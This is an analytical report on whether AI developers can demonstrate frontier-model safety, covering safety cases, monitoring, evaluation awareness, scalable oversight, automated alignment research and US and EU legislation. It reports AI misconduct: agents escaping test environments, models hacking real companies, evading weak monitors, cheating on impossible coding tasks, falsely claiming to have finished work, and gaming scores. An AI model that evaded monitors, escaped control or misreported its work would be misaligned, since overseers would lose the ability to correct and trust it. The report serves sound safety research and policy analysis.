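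The August report describes Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be more powerful than any model Anthropic had released. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping it private, including that Anthropic built it for internal work. Customers can't misuse Model 2, but Anthropic uses it internally, where the company thinks the near-term danger of sabotage is greatest.

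Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI also interrupted training in September, for the second time in three months, after AI agents escaped from a test environment. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted on evidence that something had gone wrong. Companies have so far been more willing to stop because of a visible failure than because they could not show that the risk was acceptable, and Anthropic's release pause is the main exception.

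### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category. Under the next version, from April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must instead have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At the "Critical" threshold, it needs them during development too. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

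The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the public release of a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. The case must show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The requirement also covers large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research, a danger that every company was neglecting, according to the 2024 essay.

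OpenAI defines the harm more precisely, while Google DeepMind states the form of the argument more explicitly. Neither gives a probability, so "sufficiently" and "manageable" have the same weakness as Anthropic's "low". A company could apply these words strictly, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-6.1 Astra, or relax them under commercial pressure without changing the text.

### The safety engineers' criticism

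Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases begin too late in a model's development, and they also find faults in how researchers construct them. One published template links test results directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without the argument a safety engineer would expect for why the results justify the claim. Anthropic's August report does better here because much of it consists of such arguments.

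Their other main point is about the risk that remains after a developer has taken precautions. British safety law requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of a further step would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A reviewer can use this test even when nobody can calculate the total risk, by checking whether an obvious precaution is missing. Running existing filters on contractors' exchanges would have cost little compared with building them, so the eleven-month gap would fail the test even if the risk was very low. Leaving known ways to switch off the monitors would fail it too.

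The principle can't replace a limit altogether. A developer might show that it had taken every practicable precaution and still be left with a 5% chance of catastrophe. British regulators therefore also set levels of risk they will not normally tolerate, such as a one in 10,000 annual chance of death for a member of the public.

The events of 2026 seem to support the engineers' emphasis on management. The contractor gap and the misconfigured tests were ordinary organisational failures that more sophisticated tests of the models would not have revealed. Other industries try to catch such failures by keeping a log of hazards and making somebody responsible for each.

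Published safety documents can also mislead by describing conditions that differ from real use. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that companies often run models internally without the safeguards they apply to public versions, Gioino reports. He said published evaluations may not have been representative of where the models were used. This is a good reason to distrust a reassuring summary, but a weaker reason to want fewer reports. Anthropic itself disclosed the contractor gap, the flaws in its monitoring and the break-ins. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports but now thinks he was wrong, because they contain alarming information that the company could have withheld.

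### Which risks have a defensible case

The companies' premise that nobody can show an acceptable level of risk was too sweeping in 2024, when weak models could pass simply because they weren't capable of serious harm. It is closer to the truth now, because no current argument supports a risk figure that a regulator could compare with Greenblatt's limit, let alone Russell's. Some arguments still meet a looser standard, such as whether an informed outsider would find the claim more likely than not.

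The best-supported claim is that present models can't carry out a sustained plan against their developers. In the spring of 2026, METR studied four companies and concluded that models at all of them could start small "rogue deployments", running without permission to pursue their own goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts that David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic, found cloud jobs that nobody monitored and monitors that were trivial to trick. But he found the models "comically bad" at key parts of the process, and therefore unable to do meaningful damage for now. Safety still depended largely on the models' incompetence, so a better model could invalidate the claim even if the safeguards stayed the same.

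The claim that AI can't yet replace Anthropic's researchers is also defensible. In one of the company's tests, models try to diagnose problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would manage about 85%. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain and Anthropic could edit METR's published summary. The tests that support this claim are becoming too easy to show the limits of models' abilities. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that models had also reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. The narrower claim that AI has not doubled the pace of progress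 is no longer defensible.

Anthropic can still make the inability argument for new kinds of biological weapon, but only in a weaker form. It asked teams to spend up to 16 hours on difficult research problems with Mythos 5.2's help, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model's help. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model judged poorly which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but wants to know what score would have put it above. Without that score, nobody can tell how far below the threshold the model is.

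Anthropic's case that the risk from known biological weapons is acceptable depends on filters. It can defend that case for models already on sale if the filters now cover everyone who should be subject to them. It can't yet do so for the next models, since it has stopped their general release until the filters are better.

Developers' case that the risk is acceptable is weakest for cyberattacks. Anthropic leaves them out of the core dangers in its risk report because it considers them less likely to be catastrophic by themselves. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet at hacking. Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have broken into real companies by accident, so neither developer can argue that its models lack the ability. They would have to show that safeguards reliably contain it. The break-ins happened during tests for which both companies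 had switched safeguards off.

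## Whether safety becomes easier or harder to show as systems become more capable

Developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of serious harm through cyberattacks, and they mostly can't argue it for known biological weapons either. Russell expects that showing safety will not get easier as systems built in the same way become more capable. Whether he is right depends on which other safety arguments still work once a model could do serious harm, and on how quickly researchers improve them.

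### What replaces the inability argument

Once a model could do serious harm, its developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it. Both arguments need more evidence as the model improves. Testers of safeguards must consider the strategies that the model or its users might try, and a more capable model makes more strategies possible. Developers who rely on the model's good behaviour must predict what it will do in untested situations, which become more common as people give more capable models longer and more varied work.

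In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen examples of safety arguments by how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three. The highest rated included monitoring and reading a model's "externalized reasoning", the text in which it works through a problem before acting.

Russell's claim would still be wrong if methods for showing safety improved faster than capability did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets, and notes that automating that development could widen or narrow the gap. Suppose next year's models write ten times as much code, any of which might contain a hidden flaw. If better tools let reviewers check twenty times as much as before, they will have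 time to spare, but if the tools let them check only five times as much, half the code will go unchecked. A company might also leave good tools unused to save time or money.

### Monitoring and evaluation awareness

Progress in AI has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models before their release.

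Its researchers have looked most closely at monitoring. Developers commonly use one AI model to watch another, reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026, the institute predicted that monitoring would become less effective unless somebody intervened. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

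AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

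The models in the escape test were following instructions, so the result doesn't indicate that they would try to escape on their own. But a developer who relies on safeguards has to assume that the model might try, so the risk depends on its ability to get past the monitor. Better monitors could reverse the trend, although no monitor can read reasoning that a model never writes down.

Evaluation awareness similarly weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. In one of AISI's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was in a test.

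Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. By the rule of three, the model probably misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those cases, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the same rule, they show only that it probably misbehaves less than 7.5% of the time in those conditions.

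This reading of the 96% is pessimistic, because a model can notice that a situation looks artificial and still act as it otherwise would. A model that also suspects it is being tested during real work may behave well there too. To find out whether a model behaves the same way in real use, researchers need tests that it can't tell from real use, and these become harder to build as models get better at spotting the difference.

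### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

People will eventually have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, probably with help from weaker AI systems they trust. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this works. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and estimated each side's chance of winning from its general ability.

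Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to oversee one that is stronger still. With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded in the following share of cases.

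| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, which involves hidden flaws in software | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger. Even the best rate is only about 50%, which is far too low to support a safety case by itself. The games are harder than real oversight might be in one respect, because the overseen system always plays to win, whereas a real system might be trying to help. But they are simpler than supervising a company's worth of AI agents for months.

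The results support Russell only if the capability gap between overseer and system grows. A developer could keep the gap small by improving the overseers as fast as the systems, or by making each new model only slightly more capable than the last. The overseers would then have to be nearly as capable as the systems they watch, and somebody would have to show that the overseers were trustworthy.

Safeguards also fail if somebody steals the model, because the thief can run it without them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, defined five levels of security for the numbers that make up a model. The fifth is meant to withstand the most capable governments' top-priority operations, and RAND concluded that no company could yet reach it. Theft becomes a bigger problem as models improve, because a government will spend more to steal a model that could win a cyberwar than a less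 capable one.

RAND's conclusion is more than two years old, but AI companies still seem far from the highest security level. Westover cites a case reported in October 2026 in which researchers from a cybersecurity start-up got inside Anthropic. He also says security could improve if AI becomes good enough to help with it. A company could then continue developing its models until they were useful for security work, and pause until that work was done.

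### What automated researchers can fix

The best evidence that safety may become easier to show comes from using AI to do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards).

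For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five tests for the fault. The agents shared their results and tried again. They couldn't see the test questions, copy answers from a stronger model or submit a method that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

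The methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents did not know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed methods. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the researchers.

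The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and each of the agents' scores was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company can afford many more attempts by agents.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of models could help make the next one safe, although Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

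However, reducing a fault is different from showing that a model has no dangerous faults. The agents need a score to improve, so they can't work on faults that nobody has learned to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A developer would need to know this to use current results in a safety case for a smarter model.

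Training a model to do well on a test can also make the test less informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has made their models safer or just taught them to game the tests. The hidden test in Chen and colleagues' study guards against the simplest version of this problem, but it is less useful against a model that behaves well in anything resembling a test.

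Chen and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More serious faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one. Feedback on capability is easier to get, because a developer can quickly check whether a program runs or an answer is correct. If they are right, automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, which will make safety harder to show.

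### Monitors that look inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. Their work could provide evidence, which behavioural tests can't, that a well-behaved model is not merely waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. A full explanation of how a model works would also answer Russell's complaint that developers don't understand their own systems.

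Anthropic has become less hopeful about soon getting a full explanation of how a model works. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this had proved difficult, and that the team would focus on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Researchers have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools with its working models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

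These monitors could still strengthen a safety case, particularly as models write down less of their reasoning. A developer would have to measure how often the monitors caught bad behaviour that the other safeguards missed. Somebody would also have to check that the translation was accurate, which is hard when nobody knows the model's actual reasoning.

### Mathematical guarantees

Russell wants developers to replace their present methods with ones that can support proofs. He is among the co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, which describes how such a system might work. It would have three parts:

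- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is correct

For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would describe the power stations, the lines and how demand varies. The specification might be that no line carries more current than it can bear. The verifier would prove that the system's decisions keep every line within its limit for any pattern of demand the world model allows. If certainty were impossible, it could instead prove an upper limit on the probability of an overload, which is the sort of number Russell asks for.

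Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow, but AI has made it much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. A month later, Axiom Math announced that AI agents had written a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a simple program checks every step.

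The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that an accurate world model is harder to produce than the proof. As with proofs about ordinary software, the proof can show only that a system is safe in the world as the model describes it. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, such as a storm that brings down several power lines at once, the overall risk could be as high as about 1%, even if the proof is correct.

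The statement of a mathematical theorem is usually short. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, so they can trust the result without reading the proof. A safety theorem for a chatbot would have to describe everyone who might use it and what they might do with its answers. People would have to check that description themselves, and it could be far too long for anyone to read. The theorem would also need a definition of "harm" precise enough for a computer, which nobody has written.

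AI could help write better world models and compare them with data. The approach is most promising where engineers already have good models, as they do for power grids, aircraft and computer chips. A developer might prove that the software isolating an AI model has no flaw that would let it out. This would strengthen an argument from safeguards even if the model itself remained poorly understood. The proof wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of 2026 unless it had also covered how people set up the tests.

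Proofs that take little effort to produce therefore make it easier to certify narrow systems and some safeguards, but they help much less with the general-purpose models that companies sell. This is a problem for Russell's alternative as well as for the companies. A developer who adopted his methods would probably have to give up much of what makes a frontier model useful, at least until someone could write a trustworthy world model for it.

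### When AI helps to judge AI

If researchers use one AI model to study the next, part of the evidence for the new model's safety will come from the old one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines the simplest version of this plan. People first establish that one AI agent isn't scheming. That agent helps them assess its successor, which helps assess the next, and people hand over more of the work each time.

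Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that the plan could fail even without the obvious danger of an early agent scheming and sabotaging the research. Even if every agent were honest, people might approve a dangerous model because the research contains mistakes that nobody notices.

Some research questions have clear answers, such as whether a program works. Others require judgement, such as what a test in an artificial setting implies about a model's behaviour in real use. People's judgement on such questions is sometimes systematically wrong. If developers train an agent on human approval of its answers, it learns to produce work that people approve of, and any mistakes left in that work will tend to be ones people don't catch.

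Current models already make worrying mistakes, but they are usually easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

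Combining the evidence is another problem. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% estimate that a new model is scheming. AI agents then produce ten favourable studies, each of which was twice as likely to be favourable if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, even though no individual study contains a mistake. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such an assumption.

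Errors can also build up from one generation to the next. If each approval has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten in a row are all correct is about 60%. The true figure could be lower, because a wrongly approved model would help assess its successors.

AI's help can still be useful. People can rely on an untrusted agent's work when checking it is much easier than producing it. A computer can check an agent's proof, and researchers can test its training method on hidden questions or repeat its experiment. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, and none of the cheating affected the final results. However, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

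AI's help is less reliable for decisions about which research to do and what the results mean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The final test contained 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong opinions. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

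With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Newer models don't seem to have improved. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance. The experts are also an imperfect standard, since they disagree on almost a quarter of the pairs even after the easiest sources of disagreement were removed.

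Models do much better at research on AI capabilities. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended problems in AI development and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power, though the estimate is uncertain. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Sherburn's models could learn from their experiments while those in TASTE had to judge proposals in advance. But capability and safety research often differ in this way in practice too. A company can measure whether a new model is more capable, but it can't safely find out whether the model would seize power by giving it the chance.

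### How long it might take

Amodei is optimistic that developers can make AI safe. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. "With the right choices", he writes of the risks, "we can make them very small". He also thinks companies need to slow down enough to make those choices.

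In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on people's choices, but it doesn't follow that any choice available in the next few years would make the risk very small, or that anyone could tell if one did.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. This is also a judgement rather than a calculation. Cotra finds it hard to put a limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and if she is right, both men's confidence looks premature.

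Part of the disagreement is about how much AI would help safety research. Suppose a company slows down for two years, and AI makes safety research ten times faster in the second. The company would get 11 years' worth of research in two, which might be enough to satisfy Lifland if all of it were sound. But AI would have done most of the research, so the value of that research would depend on how well people could check it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes the goal as AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. With such AI, people could do everything they would have done without it, but much faster. They would still need good evidence that their AI met this standard, and current methods are weakest at providing that kind of evidence.

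Amodei and Lifland could also both be right, because a model can be safe without anyone being able to show it. Careful companies might avoid disaster, as Amodei expects, even if nobody can know this beforehand, as Lifland argues. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely would let Anthropic continue while the evidence was inconclusive, whereas Lifland wants to prevent the development of AI that could end civilisation until people know how to build it safely.

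The evidence so far favours Russell's prediction for general-purpose models, at least while capability grows at its present rate. Monitoring is getting harder, models more often recognise when they are being tested, and the most impressive progress in automated safety research concerns faults that people already know how to measure. But the prediction depends on capability growing faster than methods for showing safety improve, and companies control how fast capability grows. They could hold it steady while researchers improve those methods. This weakens Russell's further claim that developers must change how they build AI, because waiting might be enough. Waiting would be enough only if the methods can eventually work on systems that nobody designed in detail, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

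## What laws and bills require developers to show

Companies decide how fast to build more capable models and when to release them, unless a law limits them. No American law now in force requires developers to show that a frontier model is safe before deploying it. Legislators have tried to change this with rules that differ in who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, what happens when it is inconclusive, and whether anyone can stop a release.

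### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version of SB 1047. That version let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, such as helping somebody cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer had to certify this before training began. SB 1047 never made release depend on this determination, which trade associations called impossible.

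A developer who couldn't certify that a model lacked the capability could still train it under a safety plan, as long as the developer could shut it down. After training, the developer had to test the model, and could release it with safeguards even if the tests didn't rule out the capability. The developer had to hold the model back only if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that somebody would use it to cause critical harm.

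The determination therefore exempted developers from the bill's other duties. Legislators later renamed it a "limited duty exemption". A marked-up text on LegiPlex shows that they also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". Amendments described in a California Assembly analysis then dropped the exemption and added outside audits.

In the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The earlier phrases were about the model and the evidence on it, whereas reasonable care is about the developer's conduct, and a careful developer can still produce a dangerous model. The bill covered that case with a separate ban on releasing a model that posed such a risk, or using it for anything except training, evaluation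 and legal compliance. The ban would also have applied to most internal deployment.

Under the final standard in SB 1047, developers would not have had to prove anything before a release, although they would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an auditor every year. If the attorney general sued, the state would have had to prove its case, as in most civil suits, so the claim in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* that "no one ever has to 'prove' anything" is too broad. When the evidence was inconclusive, the developer would have decided first whether to release the model, and a court could have overruled that decision.

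Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a risky setting. He did not argue that developers would be unable to comply. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any rule to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He did not explain what a regulator should do while that evidence is inconclusive.

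### State laws that require disclosure

A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be.

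*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see this approach as a way out of that dilemma, because disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. But the state still has to develop much of its ability to check companies' claims, and Singer and colleagues call the law only a first step.

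Late amendments weakened the bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public, as long as they send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office.

Under SB 53, a developer that can't tell whether its model would help somebody make a biological weapon may publish that conclusion and release the model, unless its own framework forbids the release. A stricter framework therefore creates a stricter legal duty, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

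The first version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final amendments removed both provisions. Large developers will instead have to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

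Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so the requirements may become more demanding. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with the EU's approach by the think tank CSIS, finds that across the country, too, the strictest bills have failed and the ones that passed mostly require what leading companies already do.

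### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closer to Russell's rule. Independent experts drafted its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security agree to decide in advance how much of each serious risk they will accept, and to justify the choice. They then compare each model with these limits, leaving a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and for later improvements in the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not continue to develop, sell or use the model until they have reduced the risk.

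Under the Code, the developer must show that a model's risk is acceptable. Inconclusive evidence should also count against release, because greater uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin. But the developer chooses the criteria, and the Code doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster. A company with loose criteria could pass its own test with a model that a stricter company would have to withhold.

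The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code binds neither companies nor courts, although the Commission has approved it and plans to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it. The AI Act itself is binding and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers who don't follow the Code must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other adequate way.

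The Act also lets the Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply from August 2026. The Commission could therefore stop sales of a model in Europe, but it would act on its own assessment of the danger, usually after release.

### Federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over information on request. Anyone who deployed a system without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would focus particularly on systems that might match human abilities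 across most fields or modify themselves to escape control. But the bill doesn't set a test result that a system must achieve before deployment, so a developer that cooperated fully could deploy a model after alarming results unless Congress passed another law. The Senate had not debated the bill by June 2026.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire independent evaluators, licensed by the government, to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Act defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is closer to how the FDA judges medicines than to a fixed limit like Russell's.

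An unfavourable judgement on that question would not automatically keep a model off the market, because the secretary of commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" to stop it. The secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. After a written finding, the secretary could issue a further order lasting 90 days, renewable with a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that evaluators who discovered such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

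If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The burden of proof is therefore on the government, but the standard is low. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

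Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking much harder. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026, after the company circulated it among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

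The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). It would have to consider the harm that an order blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. However, Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

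The draft is in tension with Anthropic's caution over Claude Opus 4, because the doubt that led the company to apply stricter safeguards would not be enough for the government to block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the article's sources the bill represented a policy framework it had promoted since June. After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

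In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, a clear change from the October draft. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. His proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research would apply even if nobody had shown any danger.

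The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and pause advanced AI until a new regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. No evidence of safety would lift the permanent ban, but a developer could dispute whether its system was superintelligent. The bill's summary defines the term loosely, including any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could describe some models already on sale.

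Sanders and Casar announced the bill in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes some kind of AI law more likely. But Stanton expects the White House to be unenthusiastic (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

### One model under two rules

Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and after running the best available tests, reviewers are 70% confident that it is nearly harmless and 30% confident that it is dangerous. A nearly harmless model would add a one in a million chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people, while a dangerous one would add a one in 100 chance per year.

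Under the first rule, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the added risk is below one in 10,000 per year. The model meets this limit only if it is nearly harmless. Reviewers are 70% confident that it is, so the developer can't release the model. Under the second rule, the government must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Reviewers put the chance at 30%, so the government can't block the release.

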